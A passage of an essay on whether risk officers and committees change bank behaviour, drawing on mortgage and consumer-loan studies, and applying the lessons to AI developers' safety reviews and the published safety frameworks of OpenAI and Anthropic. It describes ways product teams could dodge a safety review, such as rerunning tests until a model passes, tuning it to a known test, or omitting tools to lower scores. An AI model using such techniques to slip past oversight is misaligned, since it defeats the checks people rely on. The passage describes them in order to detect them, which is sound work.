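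The first method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in risk at banks that had to act with the change at banks that already complied. Of the 52 banks above $10 billion in both 2010 and 2014, 14 had no risk committee when the law passed and 38 had one. The main measure of risk is volatility, the standard deviation of a bank's daily share returns. It fell from 2.6% to 1.7% at the 14 banks and from 2.9% to 1.6% at the 38, so the difference in differences is

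(1.7 − 2.6) − (1.6 − 2.9) = +0.4 percentage points

Both groups became less volatile after the crisis, but volatility fell slightly less at the banks that had to create a committee. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, and it shrinks to 0.1 points after adjustments for size, capital and other traits. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the influence of anything that affected both equally, ideally including the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act.

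The estimate for CROs is less reassuring. After adjustments, volatility at the banks that had to appoint one was 0.4 percentage points higher than the comparison group's experience would predict, a difference equal to 23% of the median bank's volatility and significant at the 1% level. Tail risk was also higher. However, only four banks had to appoint a CRO, against 19 that already had one, and the difference disappears when the researchers leave out 2008 and 2009.

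The method assumes that, without the law, risk at the two groups of banks would have moved in parallel. But during the crisis, risk rose more at the banks that already had a CRO, so it had further to fall afterwards. The other four banks would then seem to have become riskier by comparison even if their new CROs had changed nothing. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that CROs raise risk.

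The second method, regression discontinuity, compares banks just above and just below the size threshold. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets should closely resemble one with $10.1 billion, except that the law requires only the larger to have a risk committee. A sudden change in risk at $10 billion would therefore suggest that the committee caused it. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets and found no significant change at the threshold. However, a $4 billion bank and a $16 billion bank differ in many ways, and even this wide range yielded only about 70 annual observations. They could not apply the method to CROs because only three suitable banks were near $50 billion.

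Expected default frequency, an estimate of the probability that a bank will default within a year, is an exception to the general picture. After adjustment, it fell more at banks that adopted a committee meeting the law's main requirements. According to the paper's conclusion, this effect disappears when the crisis years are left out, but its results without those years include a reduction of 0.235 percentage points for banks that had to create a committee. That reduction is significant at the 1% level, and the median bank's probability of default was about 0.4%. In the unadjusted figures for the full period, however, the probability fell less at these banks (from 0.52% to 0.48%) than at the others (from 0.65% to 0.48%). A benefit that appears only after adjustment is weak evidence, but it makes the finding on committees less uniform than the paper's summary suggests.

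The later journal version, *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2024), again reports no evidence that either office affects risk. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023), the researchers say they extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the calculation. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14% (17 versions), and not significantly different in the other 83%. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction. The versions reuse the same banks, so the 17 results showing higher risk are not independent of one another.

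The Dodd-Frank study makes a large reduction in tail risk unlikely, but it cannot rule out a benefit as small as the one in the RMI study. In the 2019 version, the estimated effect of a new committee on tail risk is +0.004, with a margin of error of roughly 0.008 either way, giving a range of about −0.004 to +0.012. Ellul and Yerramilli associated a one-standard-deviation rise in the RMI with a reduction of about 0.0025, which falls within that range.

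### Appointments that change little

A bank may comply with such a law symbolically, by hiring an officer or naming a committee to satisfy supervisors but giving the appointees no power. Balasubramanyan and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their results, though they doubt that closely supervised banks could get away with it. They also cite a 2015 study by Hines and Peters, who concluded that even risk committees that financial firms formed voluntarily were largely symbolic.

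The appointment may also have changed little because an executive with a different title was already doing the work. The Dodd-Frank researchers counted a bank as having a CRO only if an executive's title contained the word "risk", which excluded a chief credit officer with the same duties. Some of the four banks that appointed a CRO after 2010 may therefore have done little more than change a title.

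Some explanations do not involve weak officers. A summary of the research by LeBow College of Business (2023) suggests that the banks that stood to benefit from these offices already had them before the law. Competent risk officers might also advise one bank to take less risk and another to take more. Average risk would then stay the same even though both officers had real authority. In that case, risk at individual banks should move further in both directions after the appointments than it did at comparison banks. Fourteen banks are too few to establish that, and four are far too few.

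The average number of times the word "risk" appeared in a bank's filings rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015. The increase was no larger at banks that had to create a committee (133 more mentions) than at those that already had one (165 more). The new offices did not cause the increase, so it is not evidence that they had influence.

### Risk officers and risky derivatives

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin argue in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that appointing chief risk officers (CROs) made banks more dangerous. They wanted to explain why US banks came to hold so many new and complex derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) after regulators introduced policies to control risk-taking. Many banks had responded to those policies by appointing CROs.

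The three sociologists examined the holdings of the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell held a research chair, banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives. These contracts carry a greater risk that the other party will fail to pay, or that the bank will be unable to get out at the expected price. Banks with a CRO were not more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. This difference makes it less likely that banks with a CRO were simply expanding their derivatives trading in general.

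Pernell and her colleagues propose two mechanisms, one of which concerns the risk experts' aims. Risk managers had gained influence during the turbulent 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few executives feared a catastrophe. Risk managers then began to claim that they could raise profits by maximising risk-adjusted return, the profit a bank earns for each unit of risk. Suppose one trade should earn $5 million and could lose $10 million in a bad year, while another should earn $12 million and could lose $20 million. A manager who wants to limit losses prefers the first trade, but one who maximises risk-adjusted return prefers the second, because it earns 60 cents for each dollar at risk instead of 50. Such a manager may also regard unused room under a risk limit as waste. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell describes chief risk officers who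 saw derivatives as a way to bring risk "up to the edge of allowable limits".

Sociologists would not normally expect this behaviour from compliance staff. *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), UC Irvine's announcement of a talk by Dobbin, says earlier research had found that such professionals exaggerate the threat of government sanctions to expand their own role, which makes their employers over-comply. Whether a control function makes a company more or less cautious may depend on what its members believe their job is. Those beliefs differed even among CROs. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some who wanted to be influential advisers on important business decisions and others who wanted a formal part in managing performance.

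The other mechanism is moral licensing, psychologists' term for the tendency of people who have done something virtuous to feel freer to misbehave afterwards. Pernell and her colleagues suggest that the same can happen in an organisation. Once a bank had appointed a senior risk officer, the managers of its trading desks policed their own risky behaviour less because they believed someone else was taking care of it.

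The figures on derivatives fit both mechanisms but do not demonstrate either, since they show only what a bank held, not who wanted it. Telling the mechanisms apart would require knowing whether CROs proposed the additional trades and raised the limits, or whether traders became bolder while the limits stayed the same. Possibly neither mechanism operated, because a bank that plans to expand in complex derivatives has good reason to appoint a CRO first. This is the hedging channel that Ellul and Yerramilli describe, and adjusting for a bank's size and past business does not account for such plans.

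Pernell also points out that many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. She suggests that Canadian CROs may have had different professional aims, or that chief executives and large investors in Canada controlled them better. Either explanation would mean that having a CRO was dangerous only in combination with particular American conditions.

If Pernell and her colleagues are right about the experts' aims, American CROs influenced what banks did and used that influence to increase risk. Without them, banks would have held fewer risky derivatives. This would be a different failure from symbolic appointment, and giving the officer more power would make it worse.

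### Do the findings conflict?

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they compare different things.

| Study | What differed between banks | Period | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Strength of the risk function | 1995–2010 | Tail risk | Lower where the function was stronger |
| Aebi and colleagues | The CRO's reporting line | 2007–2008 | Share returns, return on equity | Better with a line to the board, worse with a line to the chief executive |
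| Pernell and colleagues | Presence of a CRO | 1995–2010 | Use of derivatives | More of the risky kinds with a CRO |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | A committee or CRO that the law required | 2005–2015 | Volatility, tail risk, default probability, derivatives | No consistent reduction in risk |

A strong risk function may protect a bank even if merely having a CRO does not. In the years when nearly every bank had a CRO by the RMI's broad definition, the index varied mainly with the CRO's rank and pay and the board's activity. The Dodd-Frank study compared banks with and without a CRO but did not account for how much power the CRO had. For this reason, Balasubramanyan and colleagues see their results as complementing the RMI study, and they conclude that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having a CRO.

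The studies also measure different outcomes, and each is an imperfect sign of how much risk a bank took. A high share return in 2008 does not prove that a bank took sensible risks, since it may have been lucky. A chief risk officer could more plausibly influence a bank's derivatives holdings, but banks can use derivatives to reduce risk as well as to take more of it.

The disagreement between Ellul and Yerramilli and Pernell and colleagues is harder to explain. Both teams studied many of the same large US banks over nearly the same years. Pernell and colleagues describe banks that moved their risk experts into top management and gave them much more power, which is close to what a high RMI records. Ellul and Yerramilli associate this with lower tail risk, while Pernell and colleagues associate it with more dangerous holdings. Both could be correct if powerful CROs added risky derivatives while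 restraining other business, such as careless lending. But if the derivatives did serious harm in the crisis, banks with powerful CROs should have had higher tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and Ellul and Yerramilli found the opposite.

Two other results weaken the case against CROs. The RMI had no significant relationship with derivatives trading, and the Dodd-Frank researchers, who used a similar measure to check Pernell's finding, found no significant increase at the banks that had to appoint a CRO. Neither result refutes her, because both studies counted all derivatives held for trading, whereas hers separated the risky kinds from the rest, and by her account CROs had largely turned away from risky derivatives after the crisis. It is therefore plausible that appointing CROs raised risk before 2008, but the evidence that it did so afterward is poor.

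### Committees that banks chose to have

A newer study, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2026), separates banks that created a risk committee before the Dodd-Frank Act from those that did so because of it. As in the earlier research, banks that were required to create a committee did not become less risky. Banks that created one voluntarily had lower tail risk afterwards but higher day-to-day volatility. Those whose voluntary committees had more members with expertise in risk also had fewer bad loans and earned better returns for the risk they took. During the crisis, however, large banks that had a committee in 2006 fared no better than those without one.

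The distinction helps explain why a feature can be correlated with safety across banks but have no effect when a law requires it. A board that sees a need for a committee probably staffs it properly and pays attention to it, while one that doesn't may do the minimum. But the banks with voluntary committees chose to have them, so attentive boards could explain both the committees and the lower tail risk.

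The study also draws on long interviews with the chairs of 14 bank risk committees. The chairs said they spoke with the CRO outside meetings, without the chief executive present, and sought information for themselves, which does not resemble symbolic appointment. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, they rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy at 1.7 on average. This could mean that management anticipated the committee's wishes or that the committee rarely pressed a point, and chairs have a reason to prefer the first interpretation.

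Neither this study nor the journal version of the Dodd-Frank research settles whether the CRO's reporting line matters. The law has made the question harder to study in the United States, because CROs at the largest banks must now report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, so their reporting lines no longer vary as they did in 2006. In a survey that Bank Director cites in *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer*, 81% of respondents said that the CRO reported directly to the chief executive, but this figure doesn't show how many CROs also had a working line to the board. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tried to check reporting lines from public filings and found that they couldn't. The best evidence on reporting lines is therefore still a comparison in which seven banks had a line to the board.

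### Safety officers, committees and reporting lines at AI developers

Having a safety officer or safety committee is weak evidence that an AI developer's safety function has real authority. A developer that plans to ignore its safety staff can create either one almost as easily as a developer that plans to listen to them, and has much the same public reasons to do so. The absence of such an office is more informative, but a developer without the title may still have someone who does the work, as some banks probably did.

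A committee deserves more credit if its members understand the dangers of advanced models and the developer set it up before any law, scandal or customer demanded it, rather than shortly after public criticism. The credit should be modest, given what Hines and Peters concluded about voluntary committees. A more useful test is what changed when the developer made the appointment. If the new head of safety took over an existing team with the same budget and the same place in the launch process, the developer has mainly changed a title.

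A direct reporting line from the head of safety to the board is suggestive evidence of real authority. The bank results are striking but fragile. A direct line also lets the head of safety tell the directors about a danger that the chief executive would prefer to leave out. Reporting to the chief executive should not count against a developer, because six banks are too few to establish that it does harm, and it may well be better than reporting to the head of products.

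A head of safety who reports to the board also needs protection from the chief executive. Banking Dive describes how James Lam, when he chaired the risk committee of E*Trade Bank, put in writing that the chief executive could not hire or fire the CRO, or change the CRO's pay, without the committee's approval. Without such a rule, a head of safety who goes to the board may be risking their job. The value of the reporting line also depends on who controls the board. Among the banks for which Aebi and colleagues had the information, about three-quarters had a chief executive who also chaired the board. At an AI developer whose founder dominates the directors, reporting to the board may amount to reporting to the founder, even if the line was meant to bypass them.

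Pernell's research suggests looking at the aims of the safety function as well as its position. If a developer judges its head of safety by how quickly the team clears models for release, that person may treat every safety threshold as a target to approach, as some chief risk officers apparently treated risk limits. The head of safety could then have considerable influence over launches but use it to find acceptable ways of releasing more dangerous models. Job descriptions, stated goals and bonus criteria would help outsiders judge this, but developers seldom publish the last two.

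Product and research teams may also become less careful once a safety committee exists. An engineer who used to delay a doubtful feature may send it forward, assuming the committee will catch any problem, while the committee assumes the engineers have already checked. A developer could therefore add a layer of review and end up examining its models less thoroughly. Outsiders could look for this by comparing product teams before and after the committee begins, checking whether they still run their own tests, employ their own safety engineers and withdraw features without being told to.

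## Testing whether a veto changes outcomes

Berg's mortgage study can show what happens to a single decision when a risk manager has the power to refuse it, which comparisons between whole banks can't. At the bank it studied, a fixed rule determined which loan applications needed a risk manager's approval. Applications just outside the rule show roughly what would have happened to those just inside it without a risk manager. The counterfactual definition of real authority calls for this comparison. Two related studies show how loan officers got around such checks, and the methods of all three suggest tests for an AI developer's review process.

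### The bank's approval rule

Berg examined 76,372 home loan applications made to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. The figures here come from the January 2014 draft of the study, which the *Review of Financial Studies* published in 2015.

A loan officer entered the applicants' details, such as their income, debts and the value of the home, into the bank's software. The software rated applicants from 1 for the safest to 12 for the riskiest, and calculated the loan as a percentage of the home's value. It rejected the worst applications, fewer than 1%. Loan officers could grant most of the others alone, but some combinations of rating and percentage needed a risk manager's approval. In May 2009 the bank tightened its lending standards and required this approval for more combinations.

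| Loan as a share of the home's value | Ratings needing approval until April 2009 | Ratings needing approval from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 72% | None | None |
| 72–90% | None | 8 |
| 90–100% | None | 6 to 8 |
| Over 100% | All | All |

(A loan could exceed the home's value because the bank also financed taxes and brokers' fees.) Over the whole period, 8,512 applications, or 11%, needed approval.

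The risk managers had a veto, since no loan in these groups could go ahead without their consent. They all worked in one city, never spoke to applicants, and usually decided within a day or two from electronic copies of the loan officer's documents. The loan officers' pay rose with the amount they lent, while the risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame if too many loans defaulted. In one case, a risk manager refused a loan to a couple who had two car loans and no savings and wanted to buy an old house, where nobody had budgeted for the repairs it clearly needed. Another refused application listed the same rental income twice.

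The bank had an implicit understanding that risk managers would accept a certain share of applications, so their acceptance rate of about 80% doesn't reflect only the quality of the applications. A safety committee that believes it can object to only a few launches a year would face a similar constraint.

### Why the overall default rates mislead

Berg counted a loan as a default if, within two years, the borrower fell 90 days behind or the bank judged the borrower unlikely to pay. The default rate was 2.81% for loans that officers granted alone and 3.18% for loans that a risk manager had approved. On these figures, the risk managers appear to have achieved nothing or even done harm.

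But the rule sent the risk managers the riskiest applications. The applications they reviewed had an average rating of 5.78 and an average loan of 102% of the home's value, compared with 3.75 and 71% for the rest. Measuring the risk managers' effect therefore requires comparing reviewed loans with similar loans that nobody reviewed.

One such comparison uses the 100% line before May 2009. Among borrowers with a rating of 3 or 4, 5.26% defaulted on loans of 90–100% of the home's value, which needed no review, while 1.77% defaulted on loans above 100%, which needed one. The larger loans should have been riskier, yet they defaulted about a third as often. Berg doesn't rely on this example. People who ask to borrow more than a home is worth probably differ from those who stop at 100%, and a loan officer can easily reduce a loan to get it under the line. The bank also made only 437 loans above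 the line in that period, and 13 of them defaulted.

The rating threshold that the bank introduced in May 2009 gives a better comparison. These are the default rates on loans of 90–100% of the home's value:

| Rating | Until April 2009 | From May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36% (no review) | 4.36% (no review) |
| 6 | 14.15% (no review) | 2.54% (review) |

After the change, borrowers rated 6, the worse rating, defaulted less often (2.54%) than those rated 5 (4.36%). This difference understates the effect, because without review borrowers rated 6 should default more often. Before the change, they defaulted about 1.5 times as often (14.15 ÷ 9.36). If that ratio had persisted, 6.6% of them would have defaulted in the later period (4.36 × 1.51). The actual rate was about 60% lower. The economic recovery can't explain the gap unless it helped borrowers rated 6 far more than those rated 5.

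Berg's full calculations give similar results. The odds of default fell by 59% to 61% in a difference-in-differences estimate for all the groups the new rule affected. The odds are the chance of default divided by the chance of no default, which is almost the same as the default rate when defaults are rare. A regression discontinuity estimate, based on 4,013 loans within about two rating grades of the threshold, gives a reduction of 66% to 69%. The published abstract reports a reduction of more than 50%.

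Several checks support the result. The drop between ratings 5 and 6 did not exist before May 2009, and it appeared suddenly, not as part of a trend. Borrowers' ages, incomes and loan sizes did not jump at the threshold. The bank's staff also confirmed that they used the threshold only to decide who needed approval, not for other purposes such as setting interest rates. Support was weaker when Berg used the data loan officers had first entered, to allow for those who moved applications across the threshold. The estimated reduction was then 2.9 percentage points instead of 3.3, and significant only at the 10% level.

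### Could refusals alone halve defaults?

It may seem odd that risk managers could halve defaults while accepting four applications out of five. Suppose they receive 1,000 applications, of which 5% would default if the bank granted them all. That makes 50 defaults. The risk managers refuse 200 applications, and 2.5% of the other 800 default, which makes 20. If refusals are the whole explanation, the other 30 defaults must have been among the 200 refused applications. The refused applicants would then have defaulted at a rate of 15%, three times the average. In general, if *p* is the average default rate and *r* the rate among the refused fifth,

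0.8 × *p*/2 + 0.2 × *r* = *p*, so *r* = 3*p*

By refusing a fifth of the applications, the risk managers would have caught 60% of the future defaulters, compared with 20% if they had refused the same number at random. This is difficult because the software had already used the obvious facts to grade applicants, but it is possible for someone who notices a missing repair budget or an income entered twice.

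Berg's draft instead starts from the finding that only 28% of reviewed applications became loans, against 43% of the others, which suggests that review removed about a third of the loans. The missing third would then only have had to default at twice the average rate. The draft puts their default rate at 15%, which would be correct if risk managers had removed a fifth of the loans. For a third, the rate should be 10%. The error does not change the conclusion that the bank was better off without these loans. A 10% default rate over two years is 5% a year, and the bank expected to recover about 69% of the money on reviewed loans that defaulted. It would therefore have lost roughly 1.5% a year on loans that earned a margin of about 1%.

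The reviews also seem to have reduced lending in ways other than refusals. If 43% of applications normally became loans and risk managers accepted 80%, about 34% of the reviewed applications should have become loans, but only 28% did. Some applicants may have gone to another bank while they waited, and some loan officers may have dropped weak applications to avoid defending them. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because the reviewed applicants differed from the others in many ways.

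Berg's comparison with the devil's advocate centres on how review changes loan officers' behaviour. The devil's advocate's presence alone kept the other side's proposals respectable, and a loan officer who expects an opponent may likewise check the cost of repairs, ask for missing papers or steer a doubtful applicant away. This draws on a theory by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole, who argued that two people with opposite goals, like a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, can produce a better decision than one person who has to weigh both sides. In experiments by Falk and Kosfeld, however, people who felt controlled made less effort. If the bank's loan officers did become less careful once someone else was checking, the benefits of review still outweighed the harm.

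How much changed behaviour must have contributed depends on how well the risk managers chose which applications to refuse:

| Default rate of the refused fifth, if granted | Reduction in defaults from refusals alone | Further reduction needed to halve defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Same as average | 0% | 50% |
| Twice the average | 25% | 33% |
| Three times the average | 50% | 0% |

In the middle row, the 200 refused applications would have produced 20 of the 50 defaults. The other 800 would have produced 30, a rate of 3.75%. Loan officers would have had to prevent a third of those 30 defaults to bring the rate down to 2.5%. Nobody can observe which row is correct, because the refused loans were never made and so could not default.

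Loan officers' behaviour can matter this much. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied loan officers whose bank began to reward them for bringing in business. They made 31% more loans, and the default rate rose by 24% even though the approved loans looked no different in the recorded data. The officers had overlooked unfavourable facts that the data did not capture. Loan officers at Berg's bank could have done the opposite and become more careful when their loans faced review. The borrowers' recorded traits did not change at the threshold there either. Berg also found that review helped experienced loan officers as much as inexperienced ones, so the risk managers were probably not just supplying experience that the officers lacked. He credits the opposing incentives, but these could have worked through well-chosen refusals, more careful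 loan officers or both.

A bank could separate the two effects by selecting applications for review at random and telling loan officers which ones only after they had submitted them. Officers would then prepare every application with the same care, so any remaining difference in defaults would come from the review itself.

### Re-entering data until an application passes

A threshold works only if the data that decide which side a case falls on are reported honestly. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) examined 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The veto was automatic. Software rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 and rejected any rated worse than a cut-off. Loan officers couldn't overrule a rejection, but they could change the data and ask for a new rating.

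They had a financial incentive to do so. Their bonus could reach a quarter of their salary and depended on the volume and terms of their loans, not on defaults. On 1 January 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 without lowering anyone's sales targets.

In one application from May 2009, a customer with debts of €23,000 wanted to borrow €4,000 and got a rating of 12, one grade too low. The loan officer raised the customer's recorded monthly income by €50, which made no difference, then cut the recorded debts to €10,000, which gave a passing 11. The officer then tried €19,000, got another 12, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan, all within 13 minutes.

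Some repeated entries must have been honest corrections, so Berg and colleagues looked for patterns that honest corrections would not produce. Applications with a first rating of 12 averaged 1.93 attempts when 12 was a pass and 2.76 once 12 meant rejection. About 16% of the applications that failed on the first attempt had passed by the last.

The default rates are stronger evidence. Of the loans that ended up exactly at the new cut-off, 10.1% defaulted within a year if the officer had made more than two attempts, compared with 7.8% after one or two. There was no such gap two grades above the cut-off, where officers had little to gain from another attempt. Defaults were also more common when the attempts followed each other quickly and when officers had reduced a customer's recorded debts or costs. Increases in income or assets were not linked to more defaults, probably because an officer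 needed documents to add income but could simply leave out a debt.

The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), reports that manipulation was widespread and that officers with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year. The manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

### Inflating judgements for a human reviewer

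*Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) tested whether human reviewers catch what software misses, using 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. The ratings ran from 1 (worst) to 8 and combined a firm's accounts with the loan officer's answers to seven questions about the firm's management and prospects. The loan officer could also override the result by giving a written reason. For 77% of the ratings, a credit officer then had to approve the proposed rating and could change it.

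Loan officers proposed ratings about 0.2 grades higher when someone else had to approve them, which amounts to raising roughly one rating in five by a full grade. Most banks in the study reviewed either nearly all of their ratings or almost none, so other differences between the banks could explain part of the gap. At the one bank with many reviewed and many unreviewed ratings, the estimate was 0.16 grades and statistically significant before adjusting for the officers' experience, but 0.09 and not significant after.

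The credit officers expected some inflation and reversed about one override in six. They hardly ever corrected for generous answers to the seven questions, which are harder to dispute. Experienced loan officers seem to have understood this, since they inflated the answers more and used overrides less than their junior colleagues. Brown and colleagues also checked the ratings against later defaults at two of the banks. The loan officers' judgements helped to predict which firms would default, even when the officers knew that someone would review them, but the credit officers' corrections did not.

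The results probably differ from those of the mortgage study because the reviewers had different kinds of information. Berg's risk managers worked from pay slips and property appraisals, which they could check as well as the loan officer could. The Swiss credit officers had to second-guess the loan officers' opinions about firms the loan officers knew better. An AI launch involves both kinds. A safety team can rerun a test of whether a model writes working malware, but it may depend on the product team to judge how customers will use a new feature. So a veto is likely to achieve more if the safety team can gather its own evidence.

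Evasion can also be evidence of authority, since loan officers would not have bothered to get around checks that had no consequences. If product teams at an AI developer go out of their way to avoid a safety review, the review probably matters to them, although they may be avoiding the delay and paperwork more than the risk of a refusal. Their evasion also shows that the safety function's authority is limited by rules that others have learned to manipulate.

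### What differs at an AI developer

Berg's result comes from one bank and concerns routine decisions. Its risk managers reviewed nearly 200 mortgage applications a month, each similar to thousands of earlier ones whose outcomes the bank already knew. A developer may release only a few major models a year, each with abilities that no earlier model had.

The stakes also differ. Refusing a mortgage cost the bank one loan out of tens of thousands, so senior managers had little reason to intervene, but blocking a flagship model's release could cost a developer a large part of a year's revenue. The mortgage study shows that a veto over small decisions can work when nobody senior is pushing back, but not whether a veto would hold under pressure from a chief executive.

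Mortgage losses also appear quickly and are easy to trace, and Berg needed only two years of repayment records. But someone may misuse an AI model years after its release, and investigators may never learn which model helped. Finally, the study measured the combined effect of review and veto. Risk managers who could only advise might have achieved some of the same reduction. A bank would have to compare binding reviews with advisory ones to find out how much.

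Because of these differences, researchers cannot repeat the mortgage study at an AI developer. They can still apply its method, and those of the two related studies, to smaller and more frequent decisions, such as model updates, new features and customer requests for access to a restricted model.

### Comparing cases on either side of a review rule

Suppose a developer requires a safety committee's approval for any update that scores above 50% on a test of hacking ability, and lets product teams release other updates without it. An update that scores 52% is barely more dangerous than one that scores 48%. If the committee has real authority, updates just above the line should depart from the product team's original plan more often than those just below it, by coming out late, with restrictions, or with different safeguards.

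The choice of outcome determines whether the test is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful incidents from 10% of updates to 5%, a developer would need about 430 updates on each side of the review threshold. Changes to the launch are easier to detect because they are more common. If safeguards changed in 60% of the reviewed updates and 10% of the others, fewer than 20 updates on each side would be enough. This result would show that the committee influences launches, but not that it makes them safer.

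The threshold must trigger only the committee's review. This condition held at the bank Berg studied, but it may often fail at AI developers, where the test result that sends a model to the committee may also require the product team to add safeguards. Updates above the threshold would then have stronger safeguards even if the committee approved every update without reading it. A change to the rule avoids this problem only if it moves the review requirement without changing which safeguards are required.

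This test would require the developer to keep the score of every update, including those nobody reviewed, and the version of the rule in force at the time. The developer would also need to save the product team's original plan, with a release date and a list of safeguards, before the team knew whether the update would go to the committee. It would then need to record what it actually released and any incidents that followed. It would have to look for incidents equally hard in reviewed and unreviewed updates, because if it monitored only the reviewed ones closely, they would appear to cause more harm.

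### Looking for results bunched below a threshold

If product teams manipulate results to avoid review, unusually many updates will score just under the 50% review threshold and unusually few just over it. Suppose 14 updates score between 45% and 50%, and 4 score between 50% and 55%. If each update were equally likely to fall in either range, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

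An investigator can easily miss bunching. In the banks' mortgage data, the standard test for it gave only a borderline result, according to Berg's slides. In the consumer loan data, Berg and colleagues found no bunching in the first ratings, before loan officers had changed anything. An investigator therefore needs both the first and the final result for each case, because bunching that appears only in the final results suggests that somebody moved cases across the cutoff.

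A product team may have lowered a model's score below the threshold for a good reason. If it did so by removing a dangerous ability, it has done what the rule was meant to achieve. To distinguish this from manipulation, the safety team can give the model a test that the product team has never seen. A model that has become safer should stay below the threshold, while one merely tuned to the original test should score higher again.

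This test requires exact scores, not just passes and fails, along with their margin of error and the version of the test that produced them. The developer should also record how hard the testers tried to get dangerous behaviour out of the model, including the tools they gave it and the number of attempts. Leaving out a tool lowers the score without anyone entering a false number.

### Counting repeated attempts

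Test results vary by chance, so a team that keeps rerunning a test will often get the result it wants. If a model that ought to fail has a 20% chance of passing each run, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five runs (1 − 0.8⁵). A report that mentions only the successful run would look the same as one about a model that passed on its first run.

Repeated runs can be innocent, since testers fix faulty software and engineers improve safeguards between runs. The consumer loan study suggests how to tell innocent repeats from suspicious ones. Suspicious repeats cluster among models that narrowly failed, follow each other too quickly for anyone to have fixed anything, and stop as soon as the model passes. Adding a safeguard is also a good reason to test again, while narrowing the set of questions is not. The same approach works for proposals that a product team resubmits to the safety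 committee, perhaps with softer wording or under a new label such as "minor update".

For each run, including those that failed or that someone stopped early, the developer would have to save the time, who started it, the exact model version and the test settings. For proposals, it would need every draft and the reviewers' changes. Ordinary record-keeping may not be enough. The consumer lender's official systems stored only the last attempt for each loan, and Berg and colleagues could count the others only because one little-used risk management system had saved them all. Most loan officers did not know that it saved every attempt. Engineers who know about such a log could do their trial runs elsewhere, so the log would have to cover every computer on which staff can run the model.

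## Reading an AI developer's rules on who decides

Anyone can read the rules an AI developer publishes, whereas counting its test runs or comparing updates on either side of a review threshold requires inside access. The most useful rules are in safety frameworks, which describe how companies test models for severe risks and act on the results, and in the charters of safety committees. These documents record formal authority, and they are often vague about who can stop a launch. Readers can code them by asking the same questions of every document and recording the answers in fixed categories, which keeps them from judging a company by how cautious it sounds.

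### A coding procedure

McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, asks who inside an organisation can refuse and who answers for saying yes. An answer that outsiders can check, according to McKee, needs a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. For a safety framework, those questions divide into eight:

1. Who recommends whether to launch?
2. Who decides?
3. Who can override or reverse the decision?
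4. If the safety function has not signed off, does the launch stop or proceed?
5. Must someone write an override down and report it to the board?
6. Who appoints, pays and removes the head of the safety function?
7. Who can amend the rules?
8. Do the rules cover use by the developer's own staff?

For each answer, the coder copies the operative verb and its subject. Small differences in wording matter, as three invented clauses show:

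- "The safety committee reviews every launch and may raise concerns with the chief executive."
- "A launch goes ahead 48 hours after the committee receives notice, unless the committee objects."
- "No launch goes ahead without the committee's written approval."

All three companies could truthfully announce that a safety committee examines every model, but the committees have different powers. The first committee can only advise. The second can delay a launch, but it must act within two days, so it could lose that power in practice if it has too few staff. The third can veto a launch, and the launch also stops if the committee does nothing.

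The coder counts "will" and "must" as commitments, but not "may", "aim to" or "strive to". Some sentences leave out who decides. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document explaining how the company meets its legal obligations, a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the sentence doesn't identify who approves it. The document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details, so the coder looks there for the answer.

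A limit on risk does not by itself give a safety function the right to refuse a launch. Under the same framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the chief executive or a designee decides whether to accept the risk. The rule therefore stops a launch only when management agrees that the risk is too high, and it gives the safety function no veto.

The coder records "silent" only after reading the document and any others it refers to for the answer, and never fills a gap by assuming the company does what others usually do. Silence does not mean "no", because a framework may leave out the board's power to overrule the chief executive when company law already provides it. Two people should code each document separately and publish their disagreements, which will often reveal clauses the company has left ambiguous. They should also save a dated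 copy of each document, because companies revise them frequently.

### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

The table codes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 together with its Frontier Governance Framework, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, to elect a majority of the company's board.

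| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft a risk report on which other staff comment |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a designee ("all final decisions") | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ("ultimate determination") |
| Who can override or reverse? | Management can override the group; the board "may reverse" management | Silent |
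| No sign-off from the safety function? | Proceeds if management so decides | Appears to stop; silent on a disagreement between the two deciders |
| Override written down and reported to the board? | Silent; OpenAI documents the group's own reasoning | Silent on disagreements; the board and Trust receive the decision and internal feedback |
| Who appoints, pays and removes the safety head? | Management appoints the group's members and chair; silent on the safety head | Silent |
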